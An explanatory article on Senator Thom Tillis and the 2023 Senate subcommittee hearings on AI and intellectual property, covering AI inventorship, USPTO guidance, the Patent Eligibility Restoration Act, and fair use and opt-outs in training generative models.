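# Thom Tillis and the 2023 Senate hearings on artificial intelligence, patents and copyright

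## The two hearings and what Tillis wanted from them

In the summer of 2023, a US Senate subcommittee held two hearings on artificial intelligence (AI) and intellectual property, the body of law that gives people exclusive rights in their inventions, creative works and brands. The first, on 7 June, covered patents, and the second, on 12 July, covered copyright. Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, presided over both. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, was the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party.

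The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Intellectual Property hears witnesses, questions the officials who run the patent system, and works on draft laws. Tillis revived it in 2019, according to *Senator Tillis reflects on IP legacy, pushes patent reform in final months* (Robertson, 2026). He took the chair back from Coons for the 2025–2026 Congress, and he leaves the Senate when his term ends in January 2027.

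The Senate Judiciary Committee published the official transcripts as *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property, Part I* (2024) and *Part II* (2024). The Senate numbered only these two parts, although Coons spoke of a series. The Office of Senator Chris Coons (2023) reported that the subcommittee's next hearing, later in July, was with Kathi Vidal, the director of the patent office. The "Part III" of April 2024 belongs to a separate series by a subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee.

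### Patents, copyright and generative AI

A patent gives its owner a time-limited right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In exchange, the applicant has to publish how the invention works. It must be new, useful and not obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether it meets these requirements.

Copyright covers expression, such as a novel, a painting, a recording or a computer program. The owner can control copying of the work, but anyone may use its facts and ideas. For example, a firm that finds a new malaria drug can patent the drug, while the copyright in its scientists' article about the drug doesn't stop others from making the pills. American law also permits some copying without permission under a doctrine called fair use, which judges apply case by case.

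Generative AI is software that produces new material, such as text, pictures, songs or designs for molecules, usually on a user's instruction. Developers train a model by running it over many examples and repeatedly adjusting it until its output reflects the patterns in them. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, told the July hearing that it filtered a dataset of 5 billion images and trained on 2 billion of them. In June, Corey Salsberg of the drug company Novartis had described a smaller case, in which his colleagues trained a system called Jaeger on 20,000 example compounds, gave it three with antimalarial properties to start from, and had it generate new candidates.

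Most of what the witnesses argued about follows from those two cases. American patent law requires a human inventor, but Jaeger generated the molecules. Stability AI had no arrangement to pay the people who made the pictures.

### The witnesses and the written questions

Five people testified on each day.

| Hearing | Witness | Employer | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Corey Salsberg | Novartis | Today's AI is a tool; a rigid test of inventorship could cost human inventors their patents |
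| June | Laura Sheridan | Google | People are still the inventors; the patent office should issue guidance and train its examiners |
| June | Ryan Abbott | University of Surrey and UCLA | Congress should allow patents on what AI invents, with the AI's owner as patent owner |
| June | John Villasenor | UCLA | Existing law is adequate; the inventor is the person who uses the AI |
| June | Rama Elluru | Special Competitive Studies Project | Intellectual property should be a national priority in the competition with China |
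| July | Ben Brooks | Stability AI | Training is fair use; artists can ask the company to leave their work out |
| July | Dana Rao | Adobe | Training on licensed images works; Congress should create a right against impersonation |
| July | Matthew Sag | Emory University | Training is usually fair use; copyright law needs no major overhaul |
| July | Karla Ortiz | Concept artist and illustrator | AI companies took artists' work; the law should require consent, credit, payment and transparency |
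| July | Jeffrey Harleston | Universal Music Group | Training needs consent; Congress should protect voice and likeness nationally |

Each hearing lasted about an hour and a half, and senators questioned witnesses in five-minute turns, so much of the detail is in the questions for the record, which senators send to witnesses after a hearing and the committee prints with the answers. Tillis sent questions to all ten witnesses, and he is the only senator whose written questions appear in either volume. In July he held up the stack of questions, said it was thick because his staff were excited, and told the witnesses to let their own expertise and priorities guide their answers. The July witnesses' answers fill 64 printed pages, about twice the length of the hearing itself.

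Villasenor (2023) answered the June set of questions within two weeks in *Responses to Questions for the Record*. The first question was what anyone would gain from changing the law so that an AI could be an inventor. Written questions give a witness time to think, but a senator can't press him on a weak answer as he could at a hearing.

### Tillis's case for AI, and for legislation

Tillis was enthusiastic about AI. "I think that AI is good," he said at the July hearing. In June he had said that if any of the witnesses thought AI was bad and the country should avoid it, they would have to agree to disagree. He also told the June hearing that he had signed up for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, within about a day of its release, and that he had worked in AI in the mid-1980s, when the state of the art was recognizing characters, patterns and voices. Later that afternoon he recalled his research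 job at Wang Laboratories, a Boston computer company with whole floors of computer scientists and engineers. His spoken opening remarks were brief, and his written opening statement is at page 34 of the printed record.

Tillis argued that AI would arrive even if the United States chose not to take part, so he saw the open question as whether the country would keep its historic lead in innovation. He also expected AI to help small inventors, because he thought a few clever people without much capital could now do work that had required those floors of staff at Wang. He asked the June panel what risk to small inventors he was missing.

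Nobody named one. Villasenor said AI would "democratize" innovation, a word Tillis said he used himself. Salsberg added only that people must check what the systems produce, because chatbots had given inaccurate results. The panel was a friendly one for that question, since none of its five members was there as a small inventor. Two worked for very large companies, two were professors and one came from a policy organisation.

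Despite this enthusiasm, Tillis thought Congress should get involved, and he had begun to think so before ChatGPT was released. On 27 October 2022, about a month before the release, he and Coons wrote to the heads of the patent and copyright offices and asked them to set up a national commission on AI. In the letter (Office of Senator Thom Tillis, 2022), the senators accepted that current law did not protect inventions generated by AI, but said they were "equally as interested in what the law should be". They wanted the commission to consider new kinds of rights as well as changes to existing ones. They asked for it to start by 17 October 2023 and report to Congress by the end of 2024.

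The two offices replied on 12 December 2022. By February 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) was pursuing its own AI initiative and keeping in touch with the patent office about related work there. Neither senator brought up the commission at the hearings. Tillis's view had hardened on one point by July 2023, when he said that AI could not be an inventor and that he hoped it never would be.

Tillis repeatedly called for certainty. In June he said that Congress does well when it provides certainty, and that without it the American advantage might be gone in a few years. He invited the panel to disagree, and Villasenor partly did, saying he thought patent law could already accommodate inventions that people make with AI. Tillis replied that if Congress left the matter alone, the courts might end up settling it, and that judges who did not understand the technology had already made "a lot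 of really bad decisions" in patent law. So he wanted certainty from a statute. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's July transcript he calls it "legislative certainty" and adds that anyone would be hard pressed to convince him that no action was needed.

This is a reasonable argument for legislating, but it is much less help in deciding what the legislation should contain. Requiring consent for every work in a training set would provide complete certainty, as would requiring no consent at all. Certainty can also mean less flexibility. Sag told the July hearing that the flexibility of fair use gives American companies and researchers a significant advantage, one that Israel, Singapore and South Korea had recently tried to acquire by writing fair use into their own statutes.

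Tillis did not want to rush, either. In June he said that Congress should educate its members well before it made policy, and he praised a course on AI that the Speaker of the House had arranged for House members. In July he said that Europe did not always get its digital rules right the first time, and that he would not simply copy them.

Tillis did not take a side on copyright. He began with the economic importance of the creative industries, which he said added $1.8 trillion to the American economy, almost 8 percent of it, and employed 9.6 million people. He said the patent questions in June had been largely about the future, whereas artists were facing "immediate and acute" trouble. But he also said he could see how difficult it would be for AI companies to get permission from every copyright owner first. He said he sympathized with the issues at both ends of the spectrum, and by the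 end of the afternoon he said he could sit at the witness table and present either side's case.

Tillis proposed a process instead of taking a position. Companies and creators would join work groups with the subcommittee, and those who took part could expect reasonable compromises. He warned those who stayed outside and attacked the process that "you may find yourself on the table, from my perspective". Because he hoped to write the bill, this was a fairly plain threat, and it applied to companies and creators alike. He said the matter was urgent because some colleagues in Congress regarded AI as a threat to the future. He wanted to address the legitimate complaints so that the United States could continue to lead, and he seems to have feared that others would otherwise write harsher rules.

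Tillis said little about the dangers of the technology itself. Near the end of the June hearing, he mentioned that he was on his way to a meeting on AI with Senator Mark Warner, which would partly cover the possible results of "improperly developed and secured models". He said nobody should assume that all AI systems were equally well vetted or safe. He thought the problem lay outside the Judiciary Committee's jurisdiction and called for a light touch. When Salsberg raised inaccurate answers a few minutes later, Tillis connected them with the same worry, asking whether a model was secure and whether its data could support a sound result.

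### China, and the question of a pause

In June, Tillis asked Elluru whether China had already overtaken the United States and, if not, how close it was. Her organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project, works on technology policy, and she had earlier served on the staff of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created.

She answered that the United States was in the lead, "but barely". It was ahead in chip design, new algorithms and the most advanced language models. Chip manufacturing was still contested, with Taiwan at the centre. China led in data, partly because its government collects so much. But its language models were held back because most of the internet is in English and censorship limits what Chinese developers can use. Tillis then asked what a whole-of-government approach would look like. She recommended a single body with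 expertise in intellectual property to coordinate federal policy, under the director of the patent office and the Secretary of Commerce.

This was one expert's judgement in June 2023, and she gave no measure for "barely". Later that day, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, said that China had accounted for nearly 75 percent of the world's AI-related patents between 2011 and 2021. Sheridan, citing a report, said that American companies held 70 percent of all AI patents as of 2018. These figures did not settle the question, since they can hardly be counts of the same thing and no one at the hearing tried to reconcile them. Elluru said of the Chinese filings that quantity does not always mean quality.

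As of December 2026, American companies have the strongest public models, while the best openly released models are Chinese and some months behind. Tillis was still raising concerns about China in April 2026, when he chaired a hearing on Chinese theft of American technology and warned that China was moving beyond imitation, as IPWatchdog reported in *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2026). He has never had much interest in modeling legislation on China's. When he asked the July 2023 witnesses which foreign laws were worth copying, he left China out because "whatever they agree to, they are going to rip off anyway".

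Competition with China also came up in June, in a short exchange about whether to pause AI development. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who sat in as a guest, said some experts in the industry had suggested a pause. He told the panel he thought it was neither a good idea nor doable, then asked for the panel's view.

Only two of the five witnesses, Abbott and Villasenor, answered the question about a pause. Abbott said that a pause would deprive society of the good that AI could do, that he doubted anyone could enforce it, and that other countries would not stop. Villasenor agreed for many of the same reasons and called it "totally unenforceable". Blumenthal added that the Chinese would love a pause more than anyone. Tillis did not speak to the question. With no advocate of a pause on the panel, nobody explained what it was supposed to achieve, or whether an agreement between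 countries could make it enforceable.

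## Whether AI can be an inventor, and what can be patented

### Conception and the Thaler case

In American patent law, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention. The usual definition of conception comes from an 1890 treatise by William Robinson, as Villasenor explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2023). Robinson described conception as the point at which the inventor has in mind a "definite and permanent idea" of the whole invention in working form. The Patent Act does not define conception, and courts still quote Robinson. Building the machine or making the compound is a separate step, which lawyers call reduction to practice.

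Stephen Thaler, who runs a small business in the Midwest, tested this rule by filing patent applications that named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. Abbott represented him without charge. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, ruled against Thaler because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which the judges held must be a human being. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in April 2023. It did not decide the question, although Coons told the June hearing that it had.

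Salsberg pointed out in his written answers that the judges' ruling expressly left open whether people can patent inventions they make with an AI's help. Companies like his care mostly about that question.

### A drinks container and two malaria drugs

Abbott brought to the hearing a 3D-printed model of a DABUS invention, a drinks container with a fractal surface, whose folds repeat at smaller and smaller scales. The transcript gives the system's name as "Davis". By Abbott's account, people had trained the system on general knowledge, nobody had asked it to solve any particular problem, and its user had no training in container design. DABUS combined simple ideas into more complex ones and picked out those with a useful result, in this case a larger surface that would transfer heat faster and be easier to grip. Abbott conceded that the container was hard to drink from and almost impossible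 to clean. The UK patent office examined the design and found it new, inventive and useful.

If this account is right, no human conceived the container. But it comes from the side that brought the lawsuit, and no other witness tested it. Villasenor responded that everything an AI does goes back to one or more people. That is true, but it doesn't satisfy Robinson's definition, because someone who builds a machine that might invent something does not yet have a definite idea of a container.

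Novartis's Jaeger is the more typical case, and in some ways the harder one. Salsberg (2023) reported in *Testimony of Corey Salsberg* that Jaeger generated 282 new virtual molecules. Novartis's scientists chose two, then made and tested them. Both worked strongly against malaria and were no more toxic to cells than approved drugs. Salsberg argued that the scientists were the inventors because Jaeger neither identified malaria as a problem nor recognized what it had produced.

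No scientist had either molecule in mind until Jaeger generated it, which is awkward for Novartis, so Salsberg worried that examiners and judges would apply conception too rigidly. He wanted them to read Robinson's definition alongside some older decisions. Under *Morse v. Porter* (1965), inventors can take even the key idea from someone else if they keep "intellectual domination" of the work, including the testing and selecting. Other cases hold that an invention isn't conceived until someone recognizes and appreciates it. He added that courts developed the strict test to decide which of two rivals had invented something first, but the United States now gives priority to the first to file.

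These cases fit the two molecules the scientists made, but they help much less with the other 280, which Jaeger also generated and the scientists passed over.

### Abbott's argument, and the replies

Abbott (2023) asked Congress to amend the Patent Act so that the way an invention came about could never be a reason to refuse a patent. His argument has four premises:

1. Patents exist to get useful inventions made, published and turned into products, whoever or whatever makes them.
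2. AI systems sometimes produce inventions that no human conceived.
3. Since *Thaler v. Vidal*, nobody can patent those inventions in the United States.
4. Companies will therefore use AI less in research, keep its inventions secret, or decline to develop them.

The statute gave some support to Abbott's view of the purpose of patents. Congress wrote in 1952 that "patentability shall not be negated by the manner in which the invention was made". But that sentence is in the section on obviousness, and the Federal Circuit held that it applies only there.

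He argued that some inventions have no human inventor by considering each person who might qualify. A programmer may have no idea what problems the system will later solve. A user may only ask for a solution, and telling a colleague to solve a problem does not usually make someone an inventor. A person who reads the output may need no special skill to see its value. He also cited Siemens, which had said it could not file for patents on inventions its AI generated in the 2010s.

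Salsberg opposed naming AI as an inventor, but he gave the best reason for accepting Abbott's view of what patents are for. Developing a new medicine takes 10 to 15 years and costs over $2.5 billion on average, and only about 12 percent of the drugs that enter clinical trials succeed. Finding the molecule is only the first step, so someone needs a reason to pay for the remaining development even if a machine found the molecule unaided.

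The other witnesses mostly disputed whether AI was inventing at all. *Written Testimony of Ms. Laura Sheridan* (Sheridan, 2023) describes MnasNet, a Google program that searches for good neural network designs. It found a design for recognizing images on phones that mixed two sizes of filter, where earlier phone designs had used one. Sheridan said Google could properly name its engineers as the inventors because they had appreciated the result and derived the invention from it. This raises the Jaeger problem again, because the mixture of filters came from the program.

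Abbott's prediction about companies is the weakest premise. A company that wants a patent can usually name the employee who ran the AI as the inventor, and the patent office seldom has reason to doubt the claim. *Thaler v. Vidal* stops applicants who state, as Thaler did, that no human made the invention. It deters other applicants less, although a false declaration of inventorship can bring criminal penalties and a rival can challenge the patent later.

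He also called the United States an international outlier, but his own footnotes hardly support that. By June 2023 South Africa had granted Thaler's patents and Saudi Arabia had allowed them, but Australia and Taiwan had rejected them for good, as the United States had. The UK Supreme Court ruled against Thaler that December, in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents*. The United States is more unusual in having a conception test at all, and Salsberg knew of no other country that had one.

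Abbott proposed to list the AI as the inventor on these patents and give ownership to the AI's owner, just as the owner of a cow owns its calf. Villasenor objected that the inventor might be renting the system. Elluru asked what would happen when somebody invents with an open-source model, which anyone can download and run. Abbott answered in writing that the parties could agree to a different arrangement by contract. That would work for Novartis, but a small firm using a large company's model on standard terms has little bargaining power, and Tillis had hoped AI would help inventors like these.

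### What would still count as non-obvious

Sheridan said obviousness was the question that would keep her up at night. Obviousness is judged from the standpoint of a person of ordinary skill in the field. She asked whose standpoint the office's 8,000 examiners should use if an AI can be the inventor.

Abbott (2023) replied in writing that naming an AI as inventor should not affect whether an invention is obvious, because obviousness has always been judged from the viewpoint of an average researcher, not the inventor. If average researchers in drug discovery routinely use AI, this imaginary researcher should have it too, which would make more inventions obvious. Once most research in a field is automated, the imaginary researcher might be an AI. He suggested that examiners could check whether commonly used AI can easily reproduce the invention. In his written testimony, he described the end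 point of this reasoning, at which every invention is obvious to a commonly used AI and the patent office stops granting patents under the present rules.

This is a good answer to Sheridan, and Elluru agreed that the standard would have to change whether or not AI could be an inventor. But human inventors would face the same higher standard. Testing whether AI can reproduce an invention would also be hard to do fairly, because the examiner would need a model from around the filing date that had never seen the application, and by 2026 models were changing within months. Salsberg wanted a more modest approach that would treat AI as one more tool and not assume that the ordinary researcher has the most powerful proprietary systems.

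Publishing machine-generated text can also block later patents. The website All Prior Art, online since at least 2016, uses software to recombine text from old patents into millions of mostly nonsensical "inventions". Its creators hope that some will prevent later patents. Villasenor argued that such text should not count against an inventor if no human has ever understood it. Abbott thought existing law might already exclude disclosures that nobody could find or use.

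### Tillis's written questions

Tillis asked all five witnesses the same nine written questions, with a few extra ones for Salsberg and Elluru. The answers came from Abbott, Salsberg, Villasenor, Sheridan (2023), in *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record*, and Elluru (2023), in *Questions from Senator Tillis for Ms. Rama Elluru*. These were their answers to four of the questions:

| Witness | Should an AI be a co-inventor? | Would AI inventors require a new obviousness statute? | Should there be a new property right in data? | Can trade secrecy protect AI code? |
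|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott | Yes, if it jointly conceived the invention | No | No | No comment |
| Salsberg | No, if a person qualifies | Depends on how Congress does it | Undecided | Yes, if regulators must keep the code confidential |
| Sheridan | No | Still evaluating | No | Yes |
| Villasenor | No | No good reason to change it | No | Yes, though outsiders sometimes need access |
| Elluru | Same issues as a sole AI inventor | Unclear | Worth exploring | Code needs protection, but also security scrutiny |

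Elluru warned at the hearing that a company accused of infringing a patent could argue that the patent was invalid because an AI had been a co-inventor, which the law does not allow. Salsberg thought this was wrong, because the rules on naming inventors apply only to people and leaving out an AI breaks none of them. Villasenor feared that if the law did allow AI co-inventors, every patent lawsuit could include a dispute over whether the patent should have named one.

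Tillis's eighth question asked what Congress should do, given that AI "does not itself innovate". Abbott rejected the premise. He agreed that AI does not innovate without being told to, but said some systems could already take the place of a human inventor, and more would. Villasenor called it an interesting question on which experts would differ. Salsberg broadly accepted the premise, at least in his own field, and thought AI was still far from being able to invent usable molecules by itself.

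The premise was defensible in June 2023, but it is no longer true. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that one of its internal models had found the core of a new algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The algorithm solves 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, faster than is possible under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture in computer science. By Robinson's definition, no human conceived the core idea. A mathematical result alone is not a patentable invention, and this one is little evidence of whether an AI could take a drug from an idea to a working compound. But it makes it hard to argue that inventions without a human inventor are only a distant possibility.

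### The patent office changes its mind

At the hearing, Tillis feared that courts would end up deciding inventorship, while Villasenor thought they could do so under existing law. So far the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has done more than Congress or the courts. Its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) took effect on 13 February 2024, following an executive order on AI. According to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *USPTO Issues Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), a person could use AI and still be the inventor, but had to make a "significant contribution". Each patent claim needed a human inventor. Examiners were to apply the *Pannu* factors (named after a 1998 case), which courts use to decide whether each member of a team counts as a joint inventor.

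This was close to the guidance Sheridan had requested, which would draw on joint inventorship and reassure applicants that they were naming the right humans. It also allowed for Abbott's point that a person might contribute too little to be an inventor, though in that case no patent would be available.

The office withdrew all of this on 28 November 2025. Under the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the *Pannu* factors apply only between people. One person working with an AI raises no question of joint inventorship, because an AI cannot be a joint inventor. Salsberg made the same argument in 2023. The office now classes AI systems with laboratory equipment and databases, as tools that may "generate ideas" for a human inventor. The 2025 version is clearly closest to the testimony of Novartis, which had asked the office to say expressly that an inventor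 may take ideas from AI, and of Villasenor, who had described AI as an extension of the user's mind.

It does not remove Salsberg's difficulty, however. The office kept Robinson's definition, under which an inventor must have the invention so clearly in mind that making it would take only ordinary skill. Novartis's scientists could claim to have Jaeger's molecules that clearly in mind only after reading the output, and Salsberg had described making them as a complex process that often fails. In practice the office presumes that the people an applicant names are the real inventors, so any serious challenge will probably come later, in a lawsuit, as Elluru expected.

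Rich and Borella (2025) argued that the administration had changed between the two versions but the law had not, and that the new leadership wanted examiners to be more flexible. At the June hearing, Villasenor was right that existing law could accommodate AI-assisted inventions without a new statute, but Tillis also had reason to want a firmer rule. The patent office reversed its approach in under two years and could do so again, and its guidance does not bind the courts. Throughout, AI itself has remained excluded from being an inventor, as Tillis had hoped in July 2023.

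### Patent eligibility and Tillis's bill

Salsberg told Tillis that the only patent legislation Congress needed to pass for AI at that point was reform of Section 101 of the Patent Act, which governs patent eligibility, or what kinds of things can be patented. Section 101 covers any new and useful process, machine, manufacture or composition of matter, but the Supreme Court has added exceptions for laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas.

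The present dispute is largely about the test that came out of *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014). National Law Review's *What is PERA and Why Should You Care?* (2026) explains that an examiner or judge first asks whether the patent claims an abstract idea and, if it does, whether it adds enough to that idea. Much of AI is mathematics running on a computer, so its developers' patents can be found to claim an abstract idea at the first step.

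Elluru complained that courts had been widening the exceptions since 2010, so that nobody could predict whether a patent would survive a lawsuit. She thought this was worst for small companies, which often have little besides a patent to offer investors. Sheridan, of Google, disagreed. She wrote that eligibility law had not affected the company's ability to get patents on AI, and that *Alice* had made applicants describe the technical problem and their solution in more detail. She thought this had improved applications and given other researchers more to build on. She added that more than 17 percent of all applications filed in 2020 were related to AI.

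Sheridan and Elluru may both be right, since Sheridan was describing how easily Google gets patents and Elluru was asking whether patents hold up after they are granted. The number of applications doesn't show whether granted patents hold up. Google can also afford to draft long applications and to lose some of its patents, so its experience is a poor guide to a startup's.

Tillis already supported reform and had held hearings on eligibility since 2019. On 22 June 2023, fifteen days after the patent hearing, he reintroduced the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act with Coons as co-sponsor. USIJ, an alliance of startups and inventors, welcomed the bill. It never left committee, and the two senators reintroduced it in 2025. Blackburn and Mazie Hirono of Hawaii, who had both attended the June 2023 hearing, later became co-sponsors, according to a letter of support from C4IP (2026), a group that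 campaigns for strong patents.

The current bill would replace the court-made exceptions with a defined list of exclusions in the statute, according to A&O Shearman's *The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act* (2026). It would leave the rules on novelty, obviousness and disclosure unchanged. The bill concerns what can be patented rather than who can be an inventor, so it would make some AI software easier to patent but would not help Thaler.

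Tillis chaired a hearing on the bill on 8 October 2025, with eight witnesses. IPWatchdog's *PERA 2025 Debated in Senate IP Subcommittee Hearing* (2025) reported that he was anxious to pass it before his retirement, then 452 days away. The full Judiciary Committee took it up for the first time on 14 July 2026. Donaldson's *Is the 4th Time a Charm?* (2026) reported that some witnesses argued American innovation was thriving without the bill. Several senators worried about its effect on healthcare costs. McDermott's *Tillis Signals Willingness to Tweak PERA Amid Gene Patenting Concerns* (2026) reported that Tillis indicated he was willing to adjust the bill to address concerns about patents on genes.

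Both sides claim to speak for small innovators. USIJ supports the bill on their behalf, while EFF's *Strong Opposition to the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act (PERA)* (2026) is a joint letter from groups representing startups, independent developers and users. Startups have interests on both sides because those with patents want them to survive in court, while those being sued want a cheap way to defeat bad patents.

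The bill was still a proposal on 19 November 2026, when Crane (2026) discussed in *PERA* what it would mean for healthcare. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to start again without Tillis.

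## Whether training on copyrighted works needs consent

To train a model, a developer has to copy works, which normally requires the copyright owner's permission. At the July hearing, Brooks and Sag argued that fair use generally excuses this copying, while Ortiz and Harleston argued that developers needed permission first. Ortiz was then suing Brooks's employer, Stability AI, along with the image companies Midjourney and DeviantArt, over training on her art.

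### Fair use and Sag's argument

Under Section 107 of the Copyright Act, a judge deciding whether a use is fair weighs four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of the work the user took
4. the effect on the market for the work, or on its value

Under the first factor, judges mostly ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a different purpose or character. Sag's argument depends on the narrower idea of non-expressive use, which is copying that doesn't pass the author's original expression on to a new audience. For example, a plagiarism checker copies whole student essays, but people don't use it to read them.

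Tillis had asked how many copies training involves, and Sag (2023), in *Answers to Questions*, counted at least two. The developer keeps a local copy of the data, partly to remove duplicates and toxic material. It then breaks the text into short pieces called tokens and gives each one a number. Anyone with the key could turn the numbers back into the text, so in law they are a copy too. This copying needs a fair use justification.

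Nobody on the panel disputed that developers copy works, but Ortiz and Harleston objected to the copying itself. In *Questions from Senator Tillis for Jeffrey Harleston*, Harleston (2023) wrote that developers need permission before they use a work in training. Ortiz also objected to how developers collected the copies. She described "data laundering", in which a company has an outside body gather data in the name of research and then uses it commercially. Her example in *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz* (Ortiz, 2023) was LAION, the nonprofit that compiled the images used to train Stable Diffusion. She said Stability AI had funded LAION.

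Sag then argued that a properly trained model learns patterns from the works and doesn't reproduce their expression. He compared it to a student rather than a scribe in a monastery. He allowed for exceptions, mainly when the same work appears many times in the data and the model memorizes it, or when a user asks for a famous character. He wrote that his justification would fail if ordinary use produced infringing copies.

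Ortiz had some evidence against him here. She cited researchers at the University of Maryland and New York University, who estimated that 1.88 percent of the images they generated closely copied images in LAION's dataset. She also quoted an artist's rough calculation that Lensa, an app using Stable Diffusion, might have produced 23.5 million such copies. The calculation assumes that people making portraits of themselves get copies as often as the researchers did, which is doubtful, as the artist admitted. But the researchers had looked for matches in less than 0.06 percent of the training data, so their estimate was probably low.

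Ortiz also quoted a warning Stability AI gave in September 2022, when it announced a music model. The company said such models were prone to memorization and that releasing one trained on copyrighted data could cause legal problems. It had not taken the same precaution with images. Sag was probably right that most outputs do not infringe, but his description of infringing outputs as "extremely rare" is hard to defend for a model that produces billions of images.

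Finally, Sag relied on precedent. Courts had let companies copy whole works to build search engines and plagiarism checkers, and to take software apart to see how it worked. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), Connectix copied the PlayStation's software to learn how it worked, then sold a program that competed with the PlayStation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the West Coast, ruled that the copying was fair use because the finished program contained none of Sony's protected expression.

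Blackburn asked Sag whether unlicensed training could be fair use when the AI's output replaces or competes with human work. She cited *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, in which the Supreme Court had ruled two months earlier for a photographer after Warhol reworked her portrait of the musician Prince. Sag answered that the test was whether the output took too much of an artist's original expression, and that commercial replacement "should not be the test". In his reading, the foundation lost because Warhol's picture kept the photographer's expression and served much the same purpose.

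This is a reasonable reading of the precedents, but those cases differ from that of an image generator. Connectix wanted to know how a console worked, and copyright doesn't protect a program's functions. Google Books helps readers find books. Neither company copied paintings to produce more paintings. Ortiz said that AI companies were using artists' work to compete with them in their own markets, and that generative AI had already reduced her duties on three productions. Sag could reply that copyright protects artists from copying, not from competition. In 2023 it was unsettled whether large numbers of new works that don't copy anyone's work could still count as market harm, and judges have since disagreed about it.

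### How Stability's opt-out worked

Stability AI took its 2 billion training images from LAION-5B, a public list of 5 billion image addresses with captions. Website owners could keep their images out by using robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated programs may collect, and Brooks said the dataset had been compiled in line with these files. Artists could also search the dataset for a name or an image address and ask Stability AI to leave the work out. By July 2023 the company had received requests covering more than 160 million images, and it promised to honour those requests in upcoming training.

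That is about 3 percent of the 5 billion images. If all the opted-out images were among the 2 billion used for training, they would make up 8 percent of that set, but Brooks did not say how many were. Neither his testimony at the hearing nor his *Response to questions from Senator Tillis for Mr. Ben Brooks* (2023) explained how many artists had made the requests, or whether a picture could still get in through a copy at another address. The low share might mean that most owners didn't mind, or equally that most had never heard of LAION.

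Ortiz thought many artists did not know that their work was in the dataset, and she asked what would happen to people who couldn't write a robots.txt file. Whoever runs a website controls that file, so an artist who posts work on someone else's site usually can't change it. Harleston added that artists could hardly opt out without knowing which works developers had already taken. The Copyright Alliance's *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Senate IP Subcommittee's AI Hearing* adds copyright owners' objection that making them opt out would require a change in the law.

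Timing was another problem. Ortiz said that a trained model cannot forget, and Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, pressed Brooks on how a system could unlearn a work after its artist opted out. Brooks replied that Stability AI trained some models from scratch on new data, which could leave out opted-out works. Others were adjusted versions of an existing model and might keep what it had learned. An artist who opted out therefore had to wait for a new model trained from scratch. Stability AI also released its models openly, so people could keep using the old ones.

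Both companies hoped that machine-readable tags would make opting out easier. In *Questions from Senator Tillis for Dana Rao*, Rao (2023) proposed a "Do Not Train" tag that would stay attached to an image wherever it went online. He told Coons that Congress could require companies to carry such tags. A tag would save artists from writing to every developer, but it would do little for older copies already circulating untagged. It would also leave the work of opting out to artists. In *Questions from Senator Tillis for Karla Ortiz*, Ortiz (2023) argued that this was backwards and that anyone who wants to use a work should have to find its author and ask. At the hearing, she suggested starting new models with public-domain works and licensing anything added to them.

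### Tillis's Corvette and the search for foreign models

Rao had mentioned asking an image generator for a cat driving a 1950s sports car through the desert. Tillis generated a picture of a cat in a 1960 Corvette with a surfboard and showed it to the witnesses on his phone. He asked Brooks how an artist who saw the picture and thought it drew partly on their own Corvette in South Beach would opt out. He expected a long answer and asked for the details in writing.

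This was a good test because the picture did not show which works had influenced it. The artist could search the dataset and opt out of a later model, but this would not change the picture of the cat. Tillis did not repeat the question among the 22 he sent to Brooks. In written answers, Brooks repeated the 160 million figure and mentioned plans for tags, but did not explain the process an artist would follow.

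Tillis also asked which democracies had rules worth copying or avoiding. Sag saw some merit in Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, which allows text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections of material) on works the user can lawfully access, unless the owner has opted out. The directive has a separate exception for research institutions, which owners cannot override by opting out or by contract. Sag said he couldn't see Congress adopting that part.

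In their written answers, Brooks approved of the exceptions in the European Union, Japan and Singapore, while Harleston told Tillis to avoid Japan's and Singapore's. Ortiz opposed a European-style exemption because she expected companies to get around its limits by having researchers collect their data. Any law that gives researchers more freedom than companies has this problem unless it also restricts how the data is used afterwards.

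Near the end of the hearing, Ortiz said that artists could not get consent, credit or payment until they knew what was in the datasets. Tillis agreed that this was difficult. He said that trying to work out what was in a language model was "a lot like taking roll in a dark classroom", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. The comparison suits models whose developers keep their training data secret, but it suits Stable Diffusion less well because anyone could search LAION's list. How much outsiders can learn about a model's training data depends largely on what developers choose to publish, or on what the law makes them publish.

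### Tillis's written questions on training

Tillis asked all five witnesses whether AI companies should have to keep public records of everything their models "ingested", and whether existing law on transparency and record-keeping was enough.

| Witness | Should training records be public? | Is existing law enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks | Not always; some datasets may stay closed | Yes |
| Rao | Only the names of datasets or the types of data | Start with existing frameworks |
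| Sag | A public summary, with the full data open to government audit | No |
| Ortiz | Always | Probably not |
| Harleston | Always | No |

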